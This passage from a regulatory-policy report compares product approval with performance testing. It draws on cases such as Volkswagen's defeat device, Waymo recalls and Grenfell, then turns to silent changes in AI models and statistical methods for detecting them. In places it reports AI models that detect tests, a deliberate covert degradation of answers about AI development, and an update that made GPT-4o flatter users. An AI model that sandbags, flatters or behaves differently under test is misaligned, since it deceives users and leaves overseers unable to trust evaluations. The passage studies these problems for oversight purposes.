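| Front or side impact | 2.3 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| Rollover | 12.8 per cent | 7.1 per cent |

The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that each group of cars did better in one kind of crash. Even precise estimates wouldn't show which system works better, because the study can't separate the effect of who checked the car from other differences between the two markets. European and American standards require different things, and car makers also design for independent crash-test ratings, which differ between Europe and the US.

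The two systems have also grown more alike. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine makers. Neither system prevented the worst known defects. Takata's airbag inflators, which could explode after years of heat and humidity, went into tens of millions of cars under both systems, and Volkswagen cars that cheated on emissions tests won advance approval on both sides of the Atlantic. There is no good evidence that either system produces safer cars than the other. The case for using one of them for AI therefore has to rest on something else, such as how much harm a bad product could do before a recall.

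### One set of rules for both systems

Self-driving software is difficult for both systems. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum issued one set of technical requirements in two legal forms because the countries involved belong to two treaties.

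| | UN Regulation 185 | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| **Who checks the vehicle** | An approval authority, before sale | Whoever national law names, which can be the maker |
| **How it becomes law** | Applies in member countries that have not objected or opted out | Each country decides how much to put into its own law |
| **Effect in other countries** | They recognise the approval | None automatically |

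Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object.

The global version's future in the United States is also uncertain. The country took part in the drafting, and NHTSA asked the public in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the text would conflict with existing American standards. In its analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A maker can certify that its car stops within a given distance, but it's less clear what it would mean to certify that a car poses no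 "unreasonable risk". China is writing a national rule that starts from the global draft and adds more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

### What the maker of a self-driving car must show

Overall, the draft regulation requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It also has more specific requirements, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision and that the system must try to reduce the severity of one it can't avoid. Sidley notes that the draft gave no figures for any of these requirements and required no particular technology.

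The rules rely on four things to make these general statements checkable.

- **Safety management system.** The maker must have procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicles leave service, and auditors from inside and outside the company must check them periodically.
- **Safety case.** The maker must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the conditions it is meant for, including the types of road, speeds and weather.
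- **Testing.** The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads.
- **In-service monitoring.** The maker must investigate safety problems on the road and report them to the authorities, and the vehicles must record data for this purpose.

For example, the maker of a self-driving car might claim in its safety case that the car will not enter a freeway lane that road workers have closed. To support this, it would have to argue, with evidence for each point, that the car recognises cones, signs and barriers, reacts early enough at freeway speed, and does something safe when the signs are confusing. If cars then start driving into closed lanes, the monitoring data contradict the claim, and the maker has to revise the safety case and probably the car.

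Each kind of test covers a weakness of the others. A simulator can run thousands of road closures, including strange ones, but its results are only as good as its imitation of cones, cameras and other drivers. A track test uses the real car, but only in the few situations that testers set up. Driving on public roads is fully realistic, but a car may go a very long way before it meets an unusual closure. Because a simulator can be inaccurate, the rules require the maker to show that its simulator is credible. Under the draft, authorities can also assess the simulator themselves and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. These checks are a sensible response to the "legitimate self-delusion" in nuclear power that participants at Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead's workshop heard about.

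According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. An earlier UN rule, for cars that keep their lane on motorways, could specify tests for situations such as another car cutting in, because the task was narrow. A car that does all the driving meets too many situations for any list of tests to cover, and a maker that knows the list can tune its car to pass. These are the conditions in which Coglianese and Lazer favour management-based regulation.

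### How far can a regulator trust a safety case?

The maker writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which should have identified the danger from fuel leaking near a hot pipe. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible had accepted it with about 40 per cent of its hazards still "open", largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

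A regulator can do better if it has skilled staff who look for reasons to reject the argument. The UN rules leave this to each authority, so they could reach different decisions on similar evidence. This matters under Regulation 185 because other countries must recognise the approval, and a maker could apply to the most lenient authority. Common guidance would help, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules.

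*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and says the true test will come from experience on the road. That is probably right, and it makes in-service monitoring the most important of the four elements, because a safety case written before release is a prediction and monitoring can show whether it was wrong.

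### UN Regulation 156 and software updates

A modern car's software can change overnight, long after an authority has approved it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, deals with this in countries that use type approval. The maker needs a certificate, valid for three years, showing that it has a proper system for managing updates. For each update, it must then work through these steps:

1. It identifies which vehicles will receive the update and checks that the new software is compatible with them.
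2. It assesses whether the update affects anything that an authority has approved, such as steering or braking.
3. If the update affects nothing approved, the maker may release it and keep a record.
4. If it does affect something and the existing approval no longer covers the result, the maker must first get an extension of the approval or a new one.

The approved software has an identification number for each regulation it falls under. The number changes when the approval does, and an inspector can read it from the car. The regulation also requires makers to protect updates from tampering, tell owners what an update does, and make sure a failed installation leaves the car safe.

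This handles patching better than a list of exact versions does, because a fix to the music player doesn't affect the approval of the brakes. The second step is the weakest, because the maker decides whether an update matters. Boeing made the same sort of judgement about MCAS. Auditors can at least examine the maker's records, and a false answer leaves evidence. The exemption is less useful for a self-driving system, because almost any retraining could change how the car drives.

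American carmakers can change a car's software without approval, but if the change fixes a safety defect, they must report it to NHTSA as a recall, even when every car already has the new version. In a software recall, the carmaker is therefore mostly admitting a fault publicly and promising that the fix works.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has tested that promise several times. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus, passing close to children getting off. Waymo updated its software in November and announced a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the fixes were sufficient and refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

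*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. This suggests that the August update introduced the fault. A rule like Regulation 156 would have required Waymo to assess that update before releasing it, but the company might well have concluded in good faith that nothing important had changed.

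The fix doesn't seem to have worked. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining school bus incidents in Austin in January 2026, after the recall. In November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

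Something similar happened on freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars kept entering construction zones. It recalled the fleet in June (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*) and later resumed the rides. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 6 November, a Waymo also tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

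California could act faster than NHTSA because it issues permits. A company there has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. Rules from April 2026 require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The permission names a company, a vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, so it combines features of a product list and a performance requirement. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, for example, describes a 2025 approval that extended the company's permission to new parts of the state and a new vehicle.

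On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permits to exclude freeways. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first, for closed lanes, still had no final fix by the end of the month. The second dealt with how the cars respond to police hand signals, and Waymo had completed that update before filing the recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links the second recall to a collision in which something temporarily hid the officer directing the car.

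California's restriction was much narrower than the grounding of the MAX or the American order against Fable 5. The cars could still carry passengers on city streets, where Waymo's own figures show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. When a permit lists the conditions in which a product may be used, a regulator can remove only the condition in which it failed. A health service could likewise stop an AI tool from drafting letters for children and still let it draft them for adults.

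The regulators also depended on incidents that people could see. A robotaxi in a construction zone is obvious to everyone nearby, and nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, so the state could act before a serious accident. By contrast, a wrong dose in a discharge letter may go unnoticed for weeks.

Before Waymo's cars can return to California's freeways, the company must show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. According to Potter, the department will review any corrective steps Waymo submits, and has given no timetable. The requirement does not define "reliably" with a number or a test. Waymo presumably believed in June that its cars could handle closed lanes, so the department will need stronger evidence this time than another statement that the software is fixed.

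## How have performance requirements failed in other industries?

A performance requirement with a numerical target and a test can still fail, because a maker may find a way to pass the test without delivering what the regulator wanted. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) connects this risk to the main attraction of performance requirements, which is that firms choose how to meet them. That freedom lets a firm find a cheaper or better design than the regulator would have chosen, but it also lets the firm design only for the test.

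Performance requirements can fail even when nobody cheats. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), a summary of his article, describes how American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Makers complied, but many adults also struggled with the bottles and left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early airbags passed a crash test that used a dummy the size of an average man, but they killed children and small adults in minor accidents. In both cases the regulator tested for one benefit and overlooked another, which Coglianese calls tunnel vision.

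The imaginary rule for discharge letters has the same weakness. A tool could meet the limit on omitted drugs by listing every drug the patient had ever taken, including those the doctors had stopped. The rule would also need to limit wrongly included drugs, much as China's tests penalise a chatbot that refuses too many questions.

According to Coglianese, performance requirements work badly when a regulator cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. He wrote in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such a rule "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

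### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators limited diesel cars to 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that harm the lungs. To test a car, a laboratory put it on rollers and drove it through a published sequence of speeds.

Around 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met the limit and also appealed to American buyers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six of the company's managers. They wrote software that recognised the published speed sequences, let the emission controls work properly during a test and turned them down on the road. In cars with the larger engines, this used less of the fluid that cleans the exhaust, which allowed a smaller fluid tank, more boot space and longer gaps between services.

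The cars weren't built to comply for long. When parts started to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that some cars had stayed in test mode on the road and that this was putting too much stress on the exhaust system.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company admitted to installing the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

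Researchers, not regulators, found the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with portable emissions-measuring equipment on board. The team's report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), did not name the carmakers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two cars with the worst emissions were Volkswagens.

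| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | A little over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another maker's car | Not reported | At or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route (about 10 times) |

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that three cars are a tiny sample, but the gap between laboratory and road results was far too large to be a measurement error. The third car mostly met the limit on the road, so the limit was not impossibly strict.

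In 1998 the EPA had sued the leading makers of diesel truck engines over a similar trick. Their engines met the limits at the speeds and loads used in the test, then switched to a dirtier, more fuel-efficient mode after some time on the open road. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of NOx, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The makers settled for $83 million. A decade later, software could still recognise the standard test for cars.

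A list of approved cars would not have prevented the fraud, because regulators had already approved Volkswagen's cars. Makers needed an EPA certificate for each group of vehicles and model year to sell cars in the United States, and European authorities had given the cars type approval. The certificates were based on the same laboratory test and on Volkswagen's own description of its emission controls. Approval did help to end the fraud, though. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted to the software only when it became clear that regulators would not certify the 2016 models without an explanation.

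### How Europe changed the test

After the "dieselgate" scandal, several European governments retested diesel cars on the road. Almost every recent model exceeded the NOx limit, some by more than ten times, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Worldwide, diesel cars and vans that met the limits in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times as much in real use, according to a figure the ICCT published in 2017 with a study in *Nature*.

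Much of the gap between diesel cars' emissions in tests and on the road may have been legal. In July 2026, England's High Court rejected most of the claims that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën had used unlawful devices (Vimal, *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling*, 2026). The case covered 20 sample cars, and the claimants' lawyers plan to seek permission to appeal (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). If the ruling stands, prosecuting cheats would not have been enough to clean up diesel cars. Regulators also had to change the test, because cars could pass it and still be much dirtier on the road.

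The EU had begun work on a road test in 2011, and the scandal sped it up. Since September 2019, every new car has had to come from a model that passed both this test and the laboratory one. A tester attaches portable equipment to the exhaust and drives in ordinary traffic through a town, along country roads and on a motorway. Average NOx must stay under the limit for the whole trip and for the urban part. The limit for diesels was 168 milligrams per kilometre at first and 114.4 later, compared with 80 in the laboratory. The Commission had originally proposed 128 for the first stage.

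The new test seems to have worked. Diesel cars built to the two previous European standards emitted about 800 and 450 milligrams per kilometre on the road. By November 2018, 463 diesel models on the German market had passed the road test with 168 milligrams or less. The European Court of Auditors attributed the drop mainly to makers fitting more effective exhaust treatment. Makers still chose their own technology, but doing well on rollers was no longer enough to pass.

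Even the European road test leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, so a maker could tune its cars to the conditions it does cover. Makers must now declare any software strategy that changes how the emission controls work, and authorities test cars already in use under varied conditions to look for undeclared ones. Independent groups may also test cars, if they can afford it. AI models may need similar checks, because some can detect that they are probably being tested.

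### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Performance requirements failed in New Zealand's building industry. On 1 January 1993, the country replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency in building. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. A builder could follow an official example of how to do this, or persuade the local council that another design would work. Private certifiers could approve the work instead of the council.

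In the 1990s, many builders put up houses with a smooth plaster-like cladding, complicated junctions and little or no roof overhang. Rain got in around windows, balconies and the tops of walls. Many walls had no drained gap behind the cladding, so the water stayed inside. Builders had also begun to use untreated framing timber, which rots quickly when it stays wet.

Each of these choices could look acceptable on its own, and a wall that would later leak often looked fine at inspection. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that PricewaterhouseCoopers later put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion, about 6 per cent of New Zealand's annual output. Other estimates were up to three times as high. Coglianese's upper figure for the number of affected buildings is nearly 90,000.

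In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May argued that New Zealand ended up with leaky buildings because it had loosened its controls without making anyone sufficiently accountable for whether they stayed dry. Under a detailed rule, an inspector can hold a builder to account for following the instructions, but once a government drops the instructions, somebody has to answer for the result.

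In New Zealand, councils and certifiers approved building designs whose faults would take years to appear, and news of failures spread slowly. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, a chapter from a New Zealand project on regulation, blames weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the building code. It also finds that insurance and the courts failed to identify the main causes of leaks and put a price on them. Many developers had closed their companies by the time owners sued, so councils, and therefore ratepayers, paid much of the compensation.

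Zuccollo and Hensen question, with good reason, whether the performance-based law was the cause. Vancouver had its own crisis of leaking apartment blocks in the 1980s and 1990s, under a Canadian code that was still mostly prescriptive. The untreated timber in New Zealand complied with a published standard that specified which timber to use where, so the prescriptive part of the system failed as well. The performance-based code probably made the damage worse by letting new combinations of materials spread before anyone had seen how they aged.

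A list of approved products would probably not have helped much. New Zealand's building research organisation had already appraised some of the cladding systems that later leaked. More importantly, water usually got in where two products met, and a list would have covered the cladding and the window but not the joint between them. Design rules were more useful. New Zealand later tightened its requirements for treated timber, and its official solution now calls for a drained gap behind the cladding on riskier walls.

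The same would apply to a list of approved AI products. A hospital might buy an approved letter-drafting tool and an approved record system, and its letters might still omit drugs because the two systems stored doses in different formats. A limit on omitted drugs would cover that failure if the auditor checked finished letters.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment had covered the building in panels made of two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry published its final report, on the causes of the disaster, in September 2024 (Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024)).

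England's building regulations set a performance requirement that outside walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the tower's walls did not comply. But the requirement gave no number or test, so builders relied on government guidance, which accepted panels with a fire rating called Class 0. This rating depended on small-scale tests that mainly showed how a product's surface behaved, so a panel with an aluminium face could do well even if its core was highly flammable.

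The government had reason to know this because panels of this type burned violently in a large-scale test it commissioned in 2001. It did not publish the result or tighten the guidance.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that assesses building products, had also certified the panels, issuing certificate 08/4510 for Reynobond 55 PE on 14 January 2008. The maker, Arconic, sent the certificate to the cladding contractor in April 2014 to support the use of the panels on the tower, according to volume 2 of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*. The cladding contractor passed it on to the main contractor and the architects.

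The certificate was misleading about how the panels' fire performance depended on the way they were installed. Installers can rivet the panels flat to a frame or fold them into boxes called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. Arconic's own tests had shown since 2005 that cassettes performed much worse in a fire. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately hidden this from the market and had not given the BBA the relevant results. It also criticised the BBA, which earned its income from the manufacturers it assessed, for not checking rigorously enough.

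Celotex supplied most of the insulation behind the panels. It had passed a large-scale fire test in 2014 by adding fire-resistant boards at critical points, but its marketing didn't mention the boards. Like Volkswagen, it had passed with something different from what its customers would use. The inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" among makers of the cladding and insulation for much of what went wrong. It also found failings by the architects, the contractors and the council's building inspectors, who should have checked the design against the regulations.

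Approving named products would not have saved the building on these facts. The BBA certificate was the closest thing to an entry on an approved list, and it made a dangerous product look safe. A compulsory list might have done better if the regulator had demanded every test result and approved the panels only in the form it had tested. The inquiry similarly recommended a single construction regulator, certificates that include the supporting test results, and a duty on makers to disclose a product's full testing history. Full disclosure would also be useful for AI, since a developer could otherwise run many tests and show the regulator only the best results.

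A much simpler rule would have excluded the panels. In December 2018, England banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. The ban sets a minimum fire class for the materials and doesn't name products. It limits designers far more than a requirement to "adequately resist" fire, but any product that reaches the class can still compete.

### What can be said for performance requirements

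None of these failures is a clear argument for approving products by name, since regulators or certifiers had approved Volkswagen's cars and the Grenfell panels. Defenders of performance requirements can also point to two advantages. Montgomery and colleagues argue that firms usually know better than regulators how to meet a goal in their own business, so they can meet it at lower cost. A performance requirement also lets a newcomer compete with a design the regulator hadn't considered.

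Old American rules on the strength of passenger carriages made it hard to use lighter trains from Europe and Japan, some of which protect passengers by crumpling in a controlled way. The Federal Railroad Administration has since let manufacturers show that a different design gives comparable protection in a crash.

Montgomery and colleagues accept that performance requirements are riskier when performance is hard to measure. They recommend planning clearly for testing and enforcement, watching for unintended effects, and setting large penalties where fraud is likely or would do serious harm. Penalties also have to account for the cheats who aren't caught. If a firm expects a 1 in 10 chance of getting caught, for example, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the firm gains from cheating for cheating to lose money on average.

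Volkswagen had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation by July 2026, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. This included a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion (US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017)). In Europe, by contrast, no member state had fined a carmaker for breaking the type-approval rules by early 2019, although some had imposed fines under other laws. A severe penalty deters little if authorities are unwilling to use it. Liability also deters little if it can't be enforced, as New Zealand's owners found when the developers' companies no longer existed.

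Surprise testing is probably a better first defence than punishing cheating years later, because it makes cheating harder. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for software that recognises the official test, and told makers it might use driving patterns other than the published ones. Such software is of little use if the regulator may run a different test. The regulator still has to keep the surprise tests fair, so that a maker can't fail because of conditions that no reasonable driver would meet.

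### Do performance requirements work better than design standards?

There isn't much evidence. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead found no systematic comparisons in 2003, and Coglianese wrote in 2017 that there was still little empirical research on the strengths and weaknesses of performance requirements. The best comparisons concern innovation in pollution control. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie and colleagues, 2011) used a survey of about 4,200 factories in seven countries and found qualified support for the idea that flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

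David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) examines patents for scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. Before 1990, new American coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but not more effective, since a plant gained nothing from removing more. A 1990 law replaced this requirement with a market in which a plant that polluted less could sell its spare allowances, and newly patented inventions then improved the removal rate as well. Part of this improvement may have come from rewarding plants for doing better than required, which an ordinary performance requirement does not do. For instance, a limit of 1 omission in 1,000 letters gives a maker no reason to aim for 1 in 10,000 unless hospitals can see the difference and prefer the better tool.

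## Which approach copes better when a model changes without notice?

A regulator using a list of approved products can detect an unannounced update only if the list names an exact version and somebody can check that this version is running, while a regulator using performance requirements can detect it only if somebody repeats the test. In the main documented cases since 2025, a regulator using either approach would probably have learned of the change from users' complaints or from the company itself.

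### What can change behind one product name

A hosted AI product's answers depend on much more than the model's weights, and a version number normally covers only some of what can change.

| What can change | Example | Does a version number normally record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | Yes, if the version is a dated release; not if one name covers a series of updates |
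| System prompt | The maker adds an instruction to keep answers short | Not the model's version; sometimes the product's |
| Safety filters | A classifier starts to block more questions about biology | No |
| Routing | A different model answers some requests | No |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores each weight with fewer digits to save money | Rarely |
| Settings and memory | The model reasons for less time, or loses earlier parts of a conversation | Not the model's version; sometimes the product's |
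| Connected tools | The drug database that the model consults changes its format | No |
| Servers and their software | A faulty update corrupts some answers | No |

Developers who build on a model usually reach it through an API, which lets their software send it requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that API providers typically offer pinned versions, which are supposed to stay the same. Customers have no practical way to check that they do. Providers also say little about the numerical precision at which they run models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that only two of nine companies serving Meta's Llama models disclosed any cost-saving technique that could alter the answers.

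### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without announcing it, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The model became much more flattering. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By 27 April, the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

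OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, without changing its name. An approved list that named GPT-4o would therefore have covered the flattering version too. Naming one exact release could have excluded the update, but only if OpenAI had let ChatGPT's users stay on that release. If the list had also fixed the system prompt, OpenAI's emergency change to the prompt on Sunday night would have broken the rule.

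A performance requirement would have helped only if it covered flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for this sort of flattery, known as sycophancy, and went ahead. A regulator writing a requirement in early 2025 would probably have left it out too.

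### Claude, August and September 2025

Three separate faults made Anthropic's Claude models worse in late summer 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ (2025) reports that complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the faults went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

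The average hid large differences between customers. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to keep a conversation on the server where it started. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18 per cent.

A product list would not have helped here, because customers were getting the model they had asked for and the faults were in the systems that served it. A performance requirement suits this case better because it counts bad answers whatever their cause. Suppose the discharge-letter tool ran on Sonnet 4 and normally omitted a drug from 1 letter in 2,000, but from 1 in 100 when a request was misrouted. With 16 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall rate would be about 2 in 1,000, twice the limit.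 With 0.18 per cent misrouted, it would still be about 1 in 2,000, and the tool would pass. But misrouting reached 16 per cent only in the worst hour, so an annual audit would almost certainly have missed it.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In 2026 Claude Code got worse again, this time through three changes that Anthropic made on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

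- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to make the tool faster. It explained this in the product, and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added word limits to the system prompt. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

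The models kept their names throughout, and developers who used them through the API saw no change. An approved list that named Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore not have revealed the problem. A list that named a specific release of Claude Code might have helped, because the tool has its own version numbers. Users kept on a February release would have avoided any fault introduced in a later release, but not a fault on Anthropic's servers.

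Testing did not reliably catch these problems. The word limits passed several weeks of internal testing. The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for an hour, so a regulator's test that opened a new session for each question would never have triggered it.

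### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic announced this arrangement, said it would tell users whenever a switch happened, and reported that switches affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Switching also means that a test of Fable 5 can measure a different model. On hacking tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering.

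Anthropic has since changed the arrangement while keeping the same product name. It now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, and says it has kept adjusting the safeguards since the launch. A hospital that had put Fable 5 on its list would have accepted answers from Opus 4.8, and later from Opus 5, without having examined either. This could matter in medicine because Anthropic deliberately set the biology filter to catch too much at first. A list could address this by also naming the fallback model. A performance requirement covers whichever model wrote the letter, provided the test letters trigger the filters as often as real ones do.

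Under another restriction, Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. The company estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers protested, and the day after the launch Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests would then go to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason (Fortune, 2026).

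An outsider would have struggled to find that restriction by testing. If an auditor had sent 250 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic, there would have been about a 7 per cent chance that the restriction applied to at least one of them. Critics knew about it because Anthropic had disclosed it, though obscurely.

### Repeating the same questions

The simplest way to detect a change is to ask a model the same questions at intervals and compare the scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this kind, compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks.

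Critics questioned the measures used in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" One test asked whether numbers were prime, but the first version of the paper used only primes. A model that switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no therefore seemed to lose nearly all its ability. Another test failed code that could not run directly because of formatting marks around it, even if the code itself was fine. Chauvin and colleagues add that the method takes thousands of queries, and that the study compared releases that were openly different. It showed that ChatGPT's behaviour could change a lot between releases, but it did not examine silent updates.

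Asking a model the same questions repeatedly is also fairly expensive. One project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the testing cost $5 a day. The method misses anything the questions don't cover, as OpenAI found when its tests missed a model's flattery. But if the questions resemble the real task, a regulator can interpret a fall in the score.

### Comparing two samples of answers

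Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality testing asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. It works like this:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and the same number from the service.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character or word piece.
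4. It calculates a distance: the average similarity within the trusted sample, plus the average similarity within the service's sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Suppose the trusted model answers a question with A half the time and B half the time, while the service always answers A. Two answers from the trusted model match with probability 0.5, two answers from the service always match, and an answer from the trusted model matches one from the service with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the service had also split its answers evenly, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

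In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for alterations such as reduced precision or hidden watermarks, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints (particular models as served by particular companies) in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Some of the flagged endpoints differed more from Meta's original than a completely different model would have.

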